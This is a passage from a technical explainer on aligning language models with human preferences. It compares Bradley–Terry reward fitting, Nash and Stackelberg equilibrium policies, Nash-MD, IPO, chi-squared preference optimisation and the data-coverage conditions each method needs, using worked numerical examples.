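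But when a pair has only one label, the majority is just one annotator's opinion. In Example 2, a randomly chosen annotator prefers B to A 45% of the time, so the one label for that pair will often contradict the population's majority, and the fit will reproduce the wrong answer. The result may also fail because a neural network gives similar scores to similar responses, so thousands of single labels on similar pairs can act like thousands of labels on the same pair. To the extent that this happens, the fit goes back to matching average win rates and again depends on the distribution of pairs.

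## Equilibrium policies defined by preferences alone

Bradley–Terry scores depend on the mix of pairs in the data because one number per response can't reproduce every win rate. Game theory can define the best policy directly from the win rates, without scores.

### The game and its value

Suppose two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy writes one response, and a randomly drawn member of the population picks the better of the two. The first player wins with probability

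$$p(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y}\sum_{y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,p(y\succ y')$$

where two identical responses each win half the time. A Nash policy is the choice that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;p(\pi\succ\pi')$$

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent can always choose the same policy. A policy that always writes the same response may guarantee less than one half. In Example 1, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every response loses to another one. There, such a policy can guarantee at most 40%, by always writing A.

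A player who randomises can guarantee a win rate of at least one half. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which covers games with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $v$ be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee by randomising. By the theorem, the second player can also randomise so as to hold the first to $v$, and no lower. Both players have the same options, so $v$ is also the highest win rate that the second player can guarantee, which holds the first to $1-v$. Hence $v=1-v$, so $v=1/2$. The argument applies to a language model because there are only finitely many texts up to a given length.

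A policy is a Nash policy if no response beats it more than half the time. Checking individual responses is enough because an opposing policy's win rate is an average over the responses it generates. In unusual cases, more than one policy meets this condition.

### Solving the two examples

In Example 1, let the Nash policy write A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. No response can beat this policy more than half the time, and the win rates of the policy's own responses against it average one half. If the policy writes all three, each must therefore win exactly half the time. A's win rate is 15 points above one half against B and 10 points below against C, so A wins half the time if $0.15\,b=0.10\,c$. B's win rate is 15 points below one half against A and 25 points above against C, so B wins half the time if $0.15\,a=0.25\,c$. Since the probabilities sum to one, the Nash policy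 writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

Pásztor and colleagues give a general formula for this type of cycle. As long as no group is a majority, each response's probability is one minus twice the share of people who rank it second. B gets only 20% because 40% of people rank it second. A Borda ranking, which gives points for second places, puts B first.

In Example 2, A beats B by 55% to 45% and C by 60% to 40%, so no response beats a policy that always writes A. Any policy that sometimes writes B or C loses to A more than half the time, so the only Nash policy is to write A every time.

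Neither calculation uses how often each pair appears, but in both examples the top response under the Bradley–Terry fit depends on it. The two approaches agree if one set of scores reproduces all the win rates. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring ties, the Nash policy and RLHF without a penalty then both always produce the highest-scoring response.

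The Nash policy depends on the annotator population as much as any other rule does, because the group shares enter the calculation. Munos and colleagues argue that it changes more smoothly with the population than the RLHF solution does. In their example, three types of people are equally common and the Nash policy writes three responses equally often. If one type shrinks from 33% to 30% of the population, one response's probability falls by the same three points. The RLHF solution always writes a single response, and a tiny change in the same share can switch it to a different one. The Nash policy doesn't always change smoothly, however. With only two responses, a shift in support from 51% to 49% moves it from always writing one to always writing the other.

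### An idea from voting theory

Germain Kreweras proposed the same solution for elections in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked out many of its properties in 1984. It chooses the winner with a lottery over the candidates that no other lottery beats on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. In 2015 Miroslav Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner and studied how an algorithm could learn it from repeated pairwise choices. Munos and colleagues then applied it to language models, with responses in place of candidates. Ranked ballots give a result for every pair of candidates, whereas a preference dataset leaves out most pairs of responses.

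Maximal lotteries are also insensitive to duplicates. If an exact copy of C is added, every other response has the same win rate against C and the copy, and the two split evenly against each other. Moving the copy's probability onto C in a Nash policy for the enlarged set therefore changes no win rate against the policy, so the result is a Nash policy for the original set. Conversely, starting from a Nash policy for the original set, any split of C's probability between C and its copy gives a Nash policy for the enlarged set. The total probability of C and its copy therefore stays the same as C's probability before the copy was added.

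In the earlier example from Procaccia and colleagues, adding a copy of C moves the highest Bradley–Terry score from A to B. The Nash policy produces A about 42% of the time, B 15% and C 42%, with or without the copy.

In 2016, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved a theorem that singles out maximal lotteries among random voting rules by two main requirements. One is a more general version of this property, which also covers responses that differ from each other but do equally well against every response outside their group.

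If a near-copy's win rates differ from the original's by at most one percentage point, no response beats the merged policy more than 51% of the time. The merged policy's probabilities may still differ noticeably from those of the exact Nash policy, because very different policies can all be hard to beat.

### The Stackelberg policy

Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play. The first mover, whom they call the Leader, writes a response. The second mover, the Follower, sees that response and tries to beat it. A Follower that can see the response will choose whatever beats it most often, so randomising gains the Leader nothing. Without a penalty, the Leader simply looks for the response with the best worst case:

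$$y^*\in\arg\max_{y}\,\min_{y'}\;p(y\succ y')$$

In Example 1, A's lowest win rate is 40% (against C), B's is 35% (against A) and C's is 25% (against B). The Leader therefore writes A, whose lowest win rate is the highest of the three, and the Follower answers with C. In Example 2, the Leader also writes A, and the Follower can do no better than repeat it. Like the Nash policy, these choices depend only on the preference function.

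Voting theorists call the Leader's rule the minimax or Simpson–Kramer rule, and a known weakness is that it can choose a response that loses to every other response. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each majority is 60%, and a fourth response, D, loses to each of them by 49% to 51%. The Leader chooses D because its worst result is 49%, while every other response's worst result is 40%. The Nash policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each and never produces D. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if there are no ties, a Nash policy never produces a response from outside the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it.

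### The reference policy returns

Developers rarely train without a penalty, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the learned model judges accurately. The penalty also makes the equilibrium depend on the reference policy. Munos and colleagues subtract $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the first player's payoff and apply the same penalty to the second player. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For a fixed opponent the first player faces the RLHF objective, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward. Both players use the same policy at equilibrium, so the earlier formula for the RLHF solution gives

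$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(y\succ\pi^*)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy appears on both sides because it is also its own opponent.

Suppose the reference policy in Example 2 writes A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. With $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium policy writes B 78% of the time and A 21%, although A is the Condorcet winner. With $\beta=0.01$, it writes A 96% of the time.

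Even a small $\beta$, such as the 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, can let the reference policy outweigh preferences. The probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities, so a reference policy can easily give one long response a million times the probability of another. With $\beta=0.008$, a 55% to 45% preference for the less likely response multiplies its relative probability by about 500, so the other response would still be about 2,000 times as likely.

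### Nash-MD

To find the penalised equilibrium, Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy. The blend gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Find each response's win rate against the blend.
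3. Multiply the blend's probabilities by $e^{\eta\,\times\,\text{win rate}}$ and rescale them to sum to one.

Example 1 can be worked through with a reference policy that generates all three responses equally often, $\beta=0.1$, and the step sizes from the convergence proof. In the first round the blend is the reference policy, so the update favours responses with higher average win rates. The updated policy generates B 44% of the time, A 37% and C 19%, the same order as in the Bradley–Terry fit. In the second round the opponent generates B more often, which raises A's win rate, and A becomes slightly more likely than B. Later rounds approach the penalised equilibrium of 44% A, 32% B and 24% C.

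Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. The bound covers the latest policy, so the developer doesn't have to store and average all the earlier ones. But at $\beta=0.008$ the bound is still above 12 after 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees little for a run of that length, though actual convergence may be faster.

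A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical version works with samples. The current policy writes one response, the blend writes another, and a person or model supplies the preference between them. Training makes the first response more likely if its preference exceeds one half by more than the penalty, and less likely otherwise. To sample from the blend, the program combines both models' scores for each next word. This differs from blending whole responses, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference to future work. The practical version also takes one small gradient step per round instead of solving step 3 exactly, so the convergence proof doesn't cover the version they ran.

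### Self-play and online IPO

In self-play, the current policy writes both responses. This is simpler, but training may never settle on one policy. In Example 1, training rewards C while the policy mostly writes A. Once C is common, training rewards B, and once B is common, it rewards A again. The average of the policies from all rounds can converge even while the latest policy keeps cycling.

Munos and colleagues report a proof by Shani and colleagues that self-play does converge when a penalty is added. In that proof, the speed of convergence depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response, which is extremely small for a language model.

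*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes oscillation to the single opponent, and trains against several past versions of the policy at once. It proves convergence for the average of the policies, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The paper measures progress by the duality gap, which is the best opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against its toughest opponent (with penalties included). A Nash policy has a gap of zero. In Example 1, always writing B has a gap of 30 points without penalties, because A beats B by 65% to 35%. Nobody can compute the gap exactly for a full-sized language model, because that would require finding the best possible opponent.

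Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains directly on pairs, as DPO does, but with a squared error. For each pair, it compares the chosen and rejected responses' values of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ and pushes the gap between them towards $1/(2\beta)$. If people disagree about a pair, the chosen and rejected labels pull in opposite directions, and the best gap is $\big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12\big)/\beta$. The policy has only one such value per response, so it usually can't match every pair. If a policy $q$ writes both responses in each pair, the best compromise is

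$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{p(y\succ q)}{\beta}+\text{constant}$$

With stored pairs, $q$ is the model that generated them, so IPO depends on the pair distribution through average win rates, much as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Online IPO generates new pairs with the current policy throughout training. Training can then converge only when $q=\pi$, where the formula becomes the equation for the penalised equilibrium. For this reason, Munos and colleagues describe online IPO as a form of self-play.

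The pair distribution still matters in each round of online IPO. The method reaches the equilibrium because the developer keeps replacing the pairs. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about their squared-error loss, whose derivation requires both responses to come from the current policy.

### What "needs no offline dataset" means

Pásztor and colleagues call the Nash solution independent of the dataset and write that the Stackelberg solution requires no offline dataset. This is true of the definitions, which take the preference function as given, but nobody has the preference function of a real population. Every training method in this section needs preferences between new responses, and there are three ways to get them.

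*Live annotators* can judge each pair as soon as the policy writes it. Munos and colleagues point out that this avoids errors from a learned model, but people must be available throughout training. The smallest Stackelberg experiment ran for 1,000 steps with 32 prompts per step. At one judgement per prompt, one run would need 32,000 judgements, and the search over 27 combinations of settings would need more than 860,000. The judgements would also come from a particular group of people.

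*A learned preference model* takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Munos and colleagues trained theirs on an offline dataset of 92,820 comparisons of summaries. Pásztor and colleagues also used an offline dataset, HelpSteer2, which contains 11,826 annotated dialogues. They used it to estimate the preference function for their main comparison and took their training prompts from it.

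The dataset affects a preference model less directly than it affects a reward model. A preference model can give each pair its own prediction, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, how often a pair appears makes no difference as long as it appears at all. Munos and colleagues add that a developer can keep a preference model between rounds of data collection and extend it with new comparisons.

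With limited data the frequencies matter again, as Munos and colleagues concede. A pair that never appears has the largest effect. If the data for Example 1 contain no comparisons of A with C, the model has to guess, and the Nash policy depends on its guess:

| Predicted share who prefer A to C | Nash policy writes A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| 40% (the true share) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
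| 49% | 61% | 2% | 37% |
| Any share above 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bradley–Terry scores force a ranking, so when they are fitted to majorities for A over B and B over C, they always predict that most people prefer A to C. A preference model can instead predict the true majority, but nothing in the data ensures that it will. A flexible model fitted to the same majorities may well predict that most people prefer A to C, and the Nash policy then always writes A, as the RLHF solution does.

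Using *a language model as judge* requires no new human comparisons. In their larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues used a judge model with 70 billion parameters and took the prompts from an existing preference dataset. The judge's preferences then replace those of the annotator population, so the trained policy depends on the judge's training data and instructions.

### Random answers

Without a Condorcet winner, a Nash policy gives different people different answers to the same prompt, even without a penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, barring ties, a Nash policy always gives the same response if there is a Condorcet winner and otherwise gives at least three different responses. A preference cycle alone doesn't cause this variation, because a Condorcet winner may beat every response in the cycle.

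They also calculate how often a Condorcet winner exists when a fixed number of annotators rank a growing number of responses, $n$. Each response has a weight, and each annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay between fixed limits, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The chance that a cycle exists approaches one exponentially fast.

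Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to represent human preferences, but their theorem is better evidence that a few annotators per prompt can create cycles by chance than that real populations have them. Their ranking process follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response with weight $\lambda_1$ ranks above one with weight $\lambda_2$ with probability $\lambda_1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$. The population from which the annotators come therefore has no cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem come from the small number of annotators.

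In a separate calculation about whole populations, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. Real opinions aren't random draws, so this figure doesn't measure how common cycles are in practice.

Opinions differ on whether random answers are a drawback. Liu and colleagues see them as a way to preserve minority preferences, and Munos and colleagues also consider the variety an advantage. But Nash policies preserve minority preferences unevenly. In Example 1, the Nash policy produces C more often than B, although more people rank B first. In Example 2, it never produces B, which 45% of people prefer to A.

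Pásztor and colleagues object to random policies where users need consistent and reliable answers. They propose a Leader, whose policy can give the same response every time even when preferences form a cycle, although adding a penalty makes that policy random again.

They also propose using the Follower when a person dislikes the first answer. Suppose the preferences of three equally large groups form a cycle, and a user wants the response their own group ranks first. Two independent samples from the Nash policy include it 56% of the time, and three samples 70% of the time. One response from the Leader and one from the Follower include it 67% of the time, and a second Follower response raises this to 100%. The advantage in this example comes from not repeating answers, so a Nash policy that never repeated one would do equally well.

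Pásztor and colleagues use one model as both the Leader and the Follower, and prompt it to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower. They update the Follower faster than the Leader so that it can keep up with the Leader's changes. They guarantee convergence only for the average of the policies and leave a guarantee for the latest policy to future work.

### A Markov-chain alternative

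Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, avoid the game altogether. They object that a Nash policy prepares for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. In their method, a response $x$ leads to a new response $y$ with probability

$$P(x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{U(x,z)}}$$

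where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. The method starts with a response from the reference policy and repeats this step. The distribution of responses converges to one that further steps leave unchanged, and that distribution is the trained policy.

One natural choice for $U(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers $y$ to $x$. In Example 1, if the reference policy writes all three responses equally often, the resulting policy writes A 37% of the time, B 35% and C 28%. If the reference policy writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the result is 52%, 28% and 20%. The calculation doesn't use pair frequencies, but it always requires a reference policy. A developer still has to learn $U$ from comparisons or get it from a judge.

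Koriyama and Liang prove that their method and the penalised Nash policy both give the RLHF solution if one score per response explains all the preferences. If scores explain them almost perfectly, the first step of a natural iterative version of each method nearly reproduces RLHF, with the average preference for each response over the reference policy's output as its reward. The second step corrects for most of what the scores miss, and later steps add little. They suggest that two steps may therefore capture most of the benefit when each step is expensive. The result doesn't cover strong preference cycles, where the choice between RLHF, a Nash policy and a Markov chain makes the most difference.

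## Statistical theory of what a finite dataset must contain

Ten responses form 45 pairs. If the preference function has no assumed structure, each pair has a separate win rate, so a developer needs comparisons of all 45 to learn the whole function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, nine pairs are enough if they connect all ten responses. Nash and Stackelberg policies avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption, but without it nine pairs are no longer enough to learn the whole function.

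### What each pair contributes

With a limited budget, the arrangement of the pairs affects the accuracy of the scores even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose a developer pays for 900 comparisons and all the true win rates are close to 50%:

| Arrangement | Comparisons per pair | Typical error in a fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each response against the next | 100 | 0.6 between the two ends |
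| Star: one response against the other nine | 100 | 0.28 between two of the nine |
| All 45 pairs | 20 | 0.2 between any two |

An error of 0.2 in a gap shifts a predicted win rate near 50% by about five percentage points. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, each of the 45 win rates would be estimated from only its own 20 comparisons and would typically be off by 11 points. The assumption lets every comparison help estimate the win rates of other pairs, which here reduces error as much as collecting five times the data would.

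Relying on the assumption leads to errors when it is false. In Example 1, scores fitted to any two of the three pairs predict the wrong majority on the third. The scores match the two observed pairs exactly, so the error cannot be detected from those pairs.

Some goals require less than the whole preference function. Checking that a known candidate is the Condorcet winner takes only the nine pairs that include it. Without a candidate, a developer who can choose each pair after seeing earlier results can find the Condorcet winner, if there is one, with at most 15 pairs. The developer runs a knockout tournament, then compares its winner with the responses it hasn't yet been compared with. A dataset collected in advance must include every pair to guarantee the same result. If it omits the pair A and B, and both beat every other response, the data can't show which one is the Condorcet winner.

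### Sampling error on a single pair

These counts assume exact win rates. Suppose 52% of a population prefers A to B, and 100 randomly drawn people each compare the two. A wins 52 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of about five. B wins more comparisons than A in 31% of such datasets, and the two tie in another 7%, so 100 comparisons are too few to determine reliably which response the population prefers.

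The developer needs about 1,700 comparisons for A to lead 95% of the time. If 60% of the population preferred A, about 65 would be enough. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

Choosing the wrong response in a near-tie does little harm, since a policy that always writes B loses to A by only 52 to 48. But checking that one of ten responses is a Condorcet winner requires judging it against each of the other nine. If each judgement is wrong 5% of the time, independently, at least one is wrong in 37% of datasets.

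Developers can collect pairs faster by asking for rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses aren't independent. Someone who ranks A over B and B over C has also ranked A over C. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the true reward if people rank according to a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model. With large datasets, fitting whole rankings gives smaller errors than splitting them.

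### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

A trained policy writes different responses from those in the dataset, and the reward model may be less accurate on them. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the policy that wrote the compared responses. The data cover a target policy $\pi$ if, for some finite number $C$,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

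This ratio limits how much the errors can grow. If $e(y)$ is the error in the reward of $y$, then for a single prompt

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,e(y)^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y)\,e(y)^2\;\le\;C\sum_y\pi_{\text{data}}(y)\,e(y)^2$$

In the first section's example, training with $\beta=1$ raises the probability of B from 30% to 75%, a factor of 2.5, which is the largest increase for any response. If the reference policy generated the data, the average squared error under the trained policy is at most 2.5 times the average in the data.

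Ratios for real language models are far larger because responses are long. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run in which the average ratio between the trained policy and the starting policy exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Ye and colleagues also measured a KL divergence of 456 between Google's 7-billion- and 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat models. They conclude that a developer is unlikely to learn the best policy from a dataset collected in advance.

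However, the ratio may overstate the problem, because it treats two texts that differ by a comma as unrelated, while a reward model will usually give them similar scores. A ratio of 70 billion makes the bound useless, but it does not mean the errors are large.

### Pessimism where data are thin

Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for both B and C, and the dataset contains thousands of comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives C the highest allowed score, and the RLHF solution without a penalty always outputs C. The expected loss is 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B don't reduce it.

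Pessimism means judging each policy by the lowest average reward that is still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues study this for rewards that are linear in a known list of $d$ features of the response. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function close enough to the fit to be plausible. The allowed distance is small in directions that the data compare often and large in others.
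3. Choose the policy whose worst average reward over this set is highest, measured relative to a fixed reference point.

With B as the reference point, thousands of comparisons show that A is better than B. C's one win over B does not rule out that C is much worse, so the pessimistic policy produces A.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap between the best policy's reward and the pessimistic policy's is at most a constant times

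$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\;\cdot\;\big\|\bar\phi^{*}-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\bar\phi^{*}$ is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, $v$ is the reference point, and $\Sigma$ measures how often the data compare responses that differ in each direction. The last factor is small if the data contain many comparisons that separate the best policy's responses from the reference point. In the table of ten responses, this factor is 9 between the ends of the chain. If the data contain all 45 pairs equally often, it is 3 between any two responses.

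They also construct a case with four responses in which the policy from plain maximum likelihood falls short of the best achievable expected reward by at least 0.1 at every sample size, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The constant in their bound grows exponentially with the allowed range of rewards, because when one response wins nearly every comparison, it is hard to estimate how much higher its reward is.

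A drawback of pessimism is that even if C were the best response, the method wouldn't select it on the basis of a single comparison. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that the data cover well, a requirement that reinforcement-learning theorists call single-policy coverage. Plain maximum likelihood generally needs all-policy coverage, since any policy that the data cover badly may look best by chance.

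### What DPO and RLHF need from the same data

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO with RLHF that samples new responses during training. Both use the same offline human comparisons, so "online" refers only to the responses. The analysis assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO provably needs a bound, for every possible policy, on the ratio between the policy's probability of writing a response and the reference policy's. Since a policy could write the rarest response every time, the reference policy must write every response with at least some minimum probability. For example, consider a reference policy that writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The DPO loss on comparisons of A with B depends only on how likely the trained policy is to write A relative to B. A policy that writes C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss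 as one that never writes C, if A is as likely relative to B in both.

The theorem also assumes, in DPO's favor, that the policy's implied rewards for A and B are each nearly correct, not just the difference between them. Even then, if both are slightly too low, some probability is left over for C. The KL penalty is infinite for any policy that can produce a response the reference policy never produces. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the penalty stays finite, but DPO can still drift towards texts that the reference policy almost never produces.

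Such drift is sometimes useful. For example, a model might give three responses, A, B and C, a probability of one third each, and be built so that B's log-probability changes by the average of the changes for A and C, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The data compare only A with B, and people prefer B. As training favours B over A, the probabilities of A, B and C might move to 9%, 24% and 67%. A and B both become less likely, and C, which nobody has judged, becomes the most likely. Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain how DPO can find a best response that is missing from the data, but the same shift would be a mistake if C were a bad response.

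RLHF limits the drift because it measures the KL penalty on the responses that the policy actually writes. If every fitted reward lies between $-R$ and $R$, the RLHF solution can gain at most $2R$ in average reward over the reference policy. Its penalty can't exceed that gain, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

The data then need to cover only the policies within this distance of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the product of the largest ratio among those policies and the square root of the reward model's average squared error on the data. The bound for DPO instead uses the largest ratio among all policies.

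The improvement can be small. With $R=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the divergence is 100. Even with a divergence of 5, a policy can write some response 10% of the time when the reference policy writes it about $10^{22}$ times less often. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio between the two policies' probabilities can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is bounded, and suspect that the KL penalty is therefore too weak to give RLHF a guarantee based on single-policy coverage.

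### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Zhu and colleagues saw the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical way to introduce pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is not pessimistic enough, and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1$$

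The last sum is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's own responses, which Huang and colleagues use as their measure of coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's average absolute reward error is at most the square root of the product of this sum and the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. The penalty therefore rises with the uncertainty about the policy's reward. Capping the chi-squared divergence at 5 would limit the ratio in the last example to about 50.

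The new method changes one line of DPO's code, replacing $\beta\log\rho$ with $\beta(\rho+\log\rho)$, where $\rho=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. It keeps the logarithm because it combines the KL penalty with a $\chi^2$ penalty.

Suppose the reference policy generates a response one time in a million, and the fitted reward wrongly gives it a score two points higher than any other response. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy can generate this response 99.8% of the time under the usual KL penalty, but only about 18 times in a million under the combined penalty.

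Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, and that the data need not cover the others. The reference policy covers itself perfectly, so the trained policy is never much worse than it. They take this as evidence that overoptimisation, in which true quality falls while the fitted reward keeps rising, comes partly from methods that use the data badly and not always from too little information in the data.

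The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the responses in the dataset were sampled from the reference policy. Like any pessimistic method, this one limits how much the policy favors a rare response, even when that response really is two points better.

### Why an equilibrium needs data on deviations

For general preferences, coverage of the best policy is no longer enough. If A is the Condorcet winner, the Nash policy always outputs A, so pairs of responses sampled from it only compare A with itself. To know that A is the equilibrium, the developer must know how every other response compares with A.

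Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved the general result with two small games. Each player has two options, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the dataset shows the payoffs for three of the four combinations. The games have the same payoffs for those three but different payoffs for the fourth, so their equilibria differ. However much data there is on the three combinations, any pair of strategies leaves the players a combined gain of at least 0.25 from switching strategies in at least one of the games.

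Unlike preference games, their games aren't symmetric, but the argument carries over. For example, among ten responses, A and B might each win 90% of comparisons against the other eight, and the dataset might give exact win rates for every pair except A against B. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy always writes A, and if 90% prefer B to A, it always writes B. A developer can't tell from the dataset which case holds. Any policy loses at least 70% of the time to some response in one of the two cases, and an even mix of A and B achieves that minimum. A Bradley–Terry fit would give A and B equal scores and predict that people are evenly split between them, which is wrong in both cases.

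Cui and Du show that a dataset is sufficient if it covers every situation in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other does anything. Their pessimistic algorithm then finds the equilibrium with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They also prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general. With a Condorcet winner among ten responses, the condition requires data on the nine pairs that include the winner. If the Nash policy mixes three of the ten responses, it requires 24 pairs, with three among the mixed responses and 21 between them and the other seven. A developer who doesn't know the equilibrium can't know which pairs the dataset must include.

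Huang and colleagues also prove that single-policy coverage can't be enough for general preferences. The self-play version of their method works under local coverage, a condition stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than Cui and Du's.

### Guarantees for general preferences

Ye and colleagues extend pessimism to the penalised preference game. They assume a finite list of $N$ candidate preference functions that includes the true one. From an offline dataset, their method finds the candidate that fits best and keeps all others that nearly agree with it on the compared pairs. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff over all opponents and all remaining candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy's payoff against its toughest opponent falls short of the equilibrium's by at most

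$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

The coverage term $C$ compares a candidate's error on comparisons between the Nash policy and an opponent with its error on the data, taking the worst case over candidates and opponents. It is a version of the deviation coverage that Cui and Du require, but it uses errors in predicted preferences instead of the probabilities of individual texts. If the candidates generalise well, $C$ can therefore stay moderate even when the probability ratio is huge.

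With a million candidates, $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, the bound falls to five percentage points after about 215,000 comparisons. With $C=10$, reaching the same bound takes ten times as many. A neural network can represent far more than a million preference functions, so the guarantee for a real preference model would be weaker.

Collecting comparisons online removes the dependence on $C$. In each round, one policy plays the equilibrium of the preference function that best fits the data so far. A second policy gives the responses whose comparison with the first policy's responses is most uncertain under those data. People compare the two policies' responses, and the developer refits the preference function. The required number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a preference function that fits all the earlier comparisons can mispredict new ones.

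Ye and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a policy close to the equilibrium, and they use a separate validation set to choose among the rounds. If ten rounds suffice, reaching a five-point error with the same $N$ and $\delta$ takes about 1.4 million comparisons per round. Searching for the most uncertain policy is impractical for a language model, so they take the best of several samples from the first policy, a substitute the proof doesn't cover.

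### Responses that rarely appear

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a bound that shows how much a single rare response can matter. They consider one prompt with $m$ possible responses and $n$ annotators, each of whom makes $q$ comparisons. Both responses in every pair come independently from the same distribution, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest response. The guarantee for the Nash policy's average utility loses a term for sampling error, which up to constants is

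$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\min\{1,\;q\,\mu_{\min}^2\}}}+\frac{\log(mn)}{n\,\mu_{\min}^2}$$

The square appears because two responses that each have probability $\mu_{\min}$ are paired in only about $2\mu_{\min}^2$ of the comparisons. With one comparison per annotator, a tenfold drop in $\mu_{\min}$ requires roughly a hundred times as many annotators for the same bound. If one of ten equally common responses becomes rarer, so that $\mu_{\min}$ falls from 10% to 0.1%, the required number of annotators rises about ten-thousandfold.

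This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller, but rare pairs can still cause large errors. In Example 2, the Nash policy always writes A. Suppose the developer knows two of the three win rates exactly but has only one comparison of A with C. There is a 40% chance that C wins that comparison. If it does, C's estimated win rate against A is 100%, and the Nash policy computed from the data writes A 45% of the time, B 50% and C 5%.

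When there is no limit on the distance from the reference policy, the bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF grows as $\mu_{\min}$ falls, as with Nash policies.

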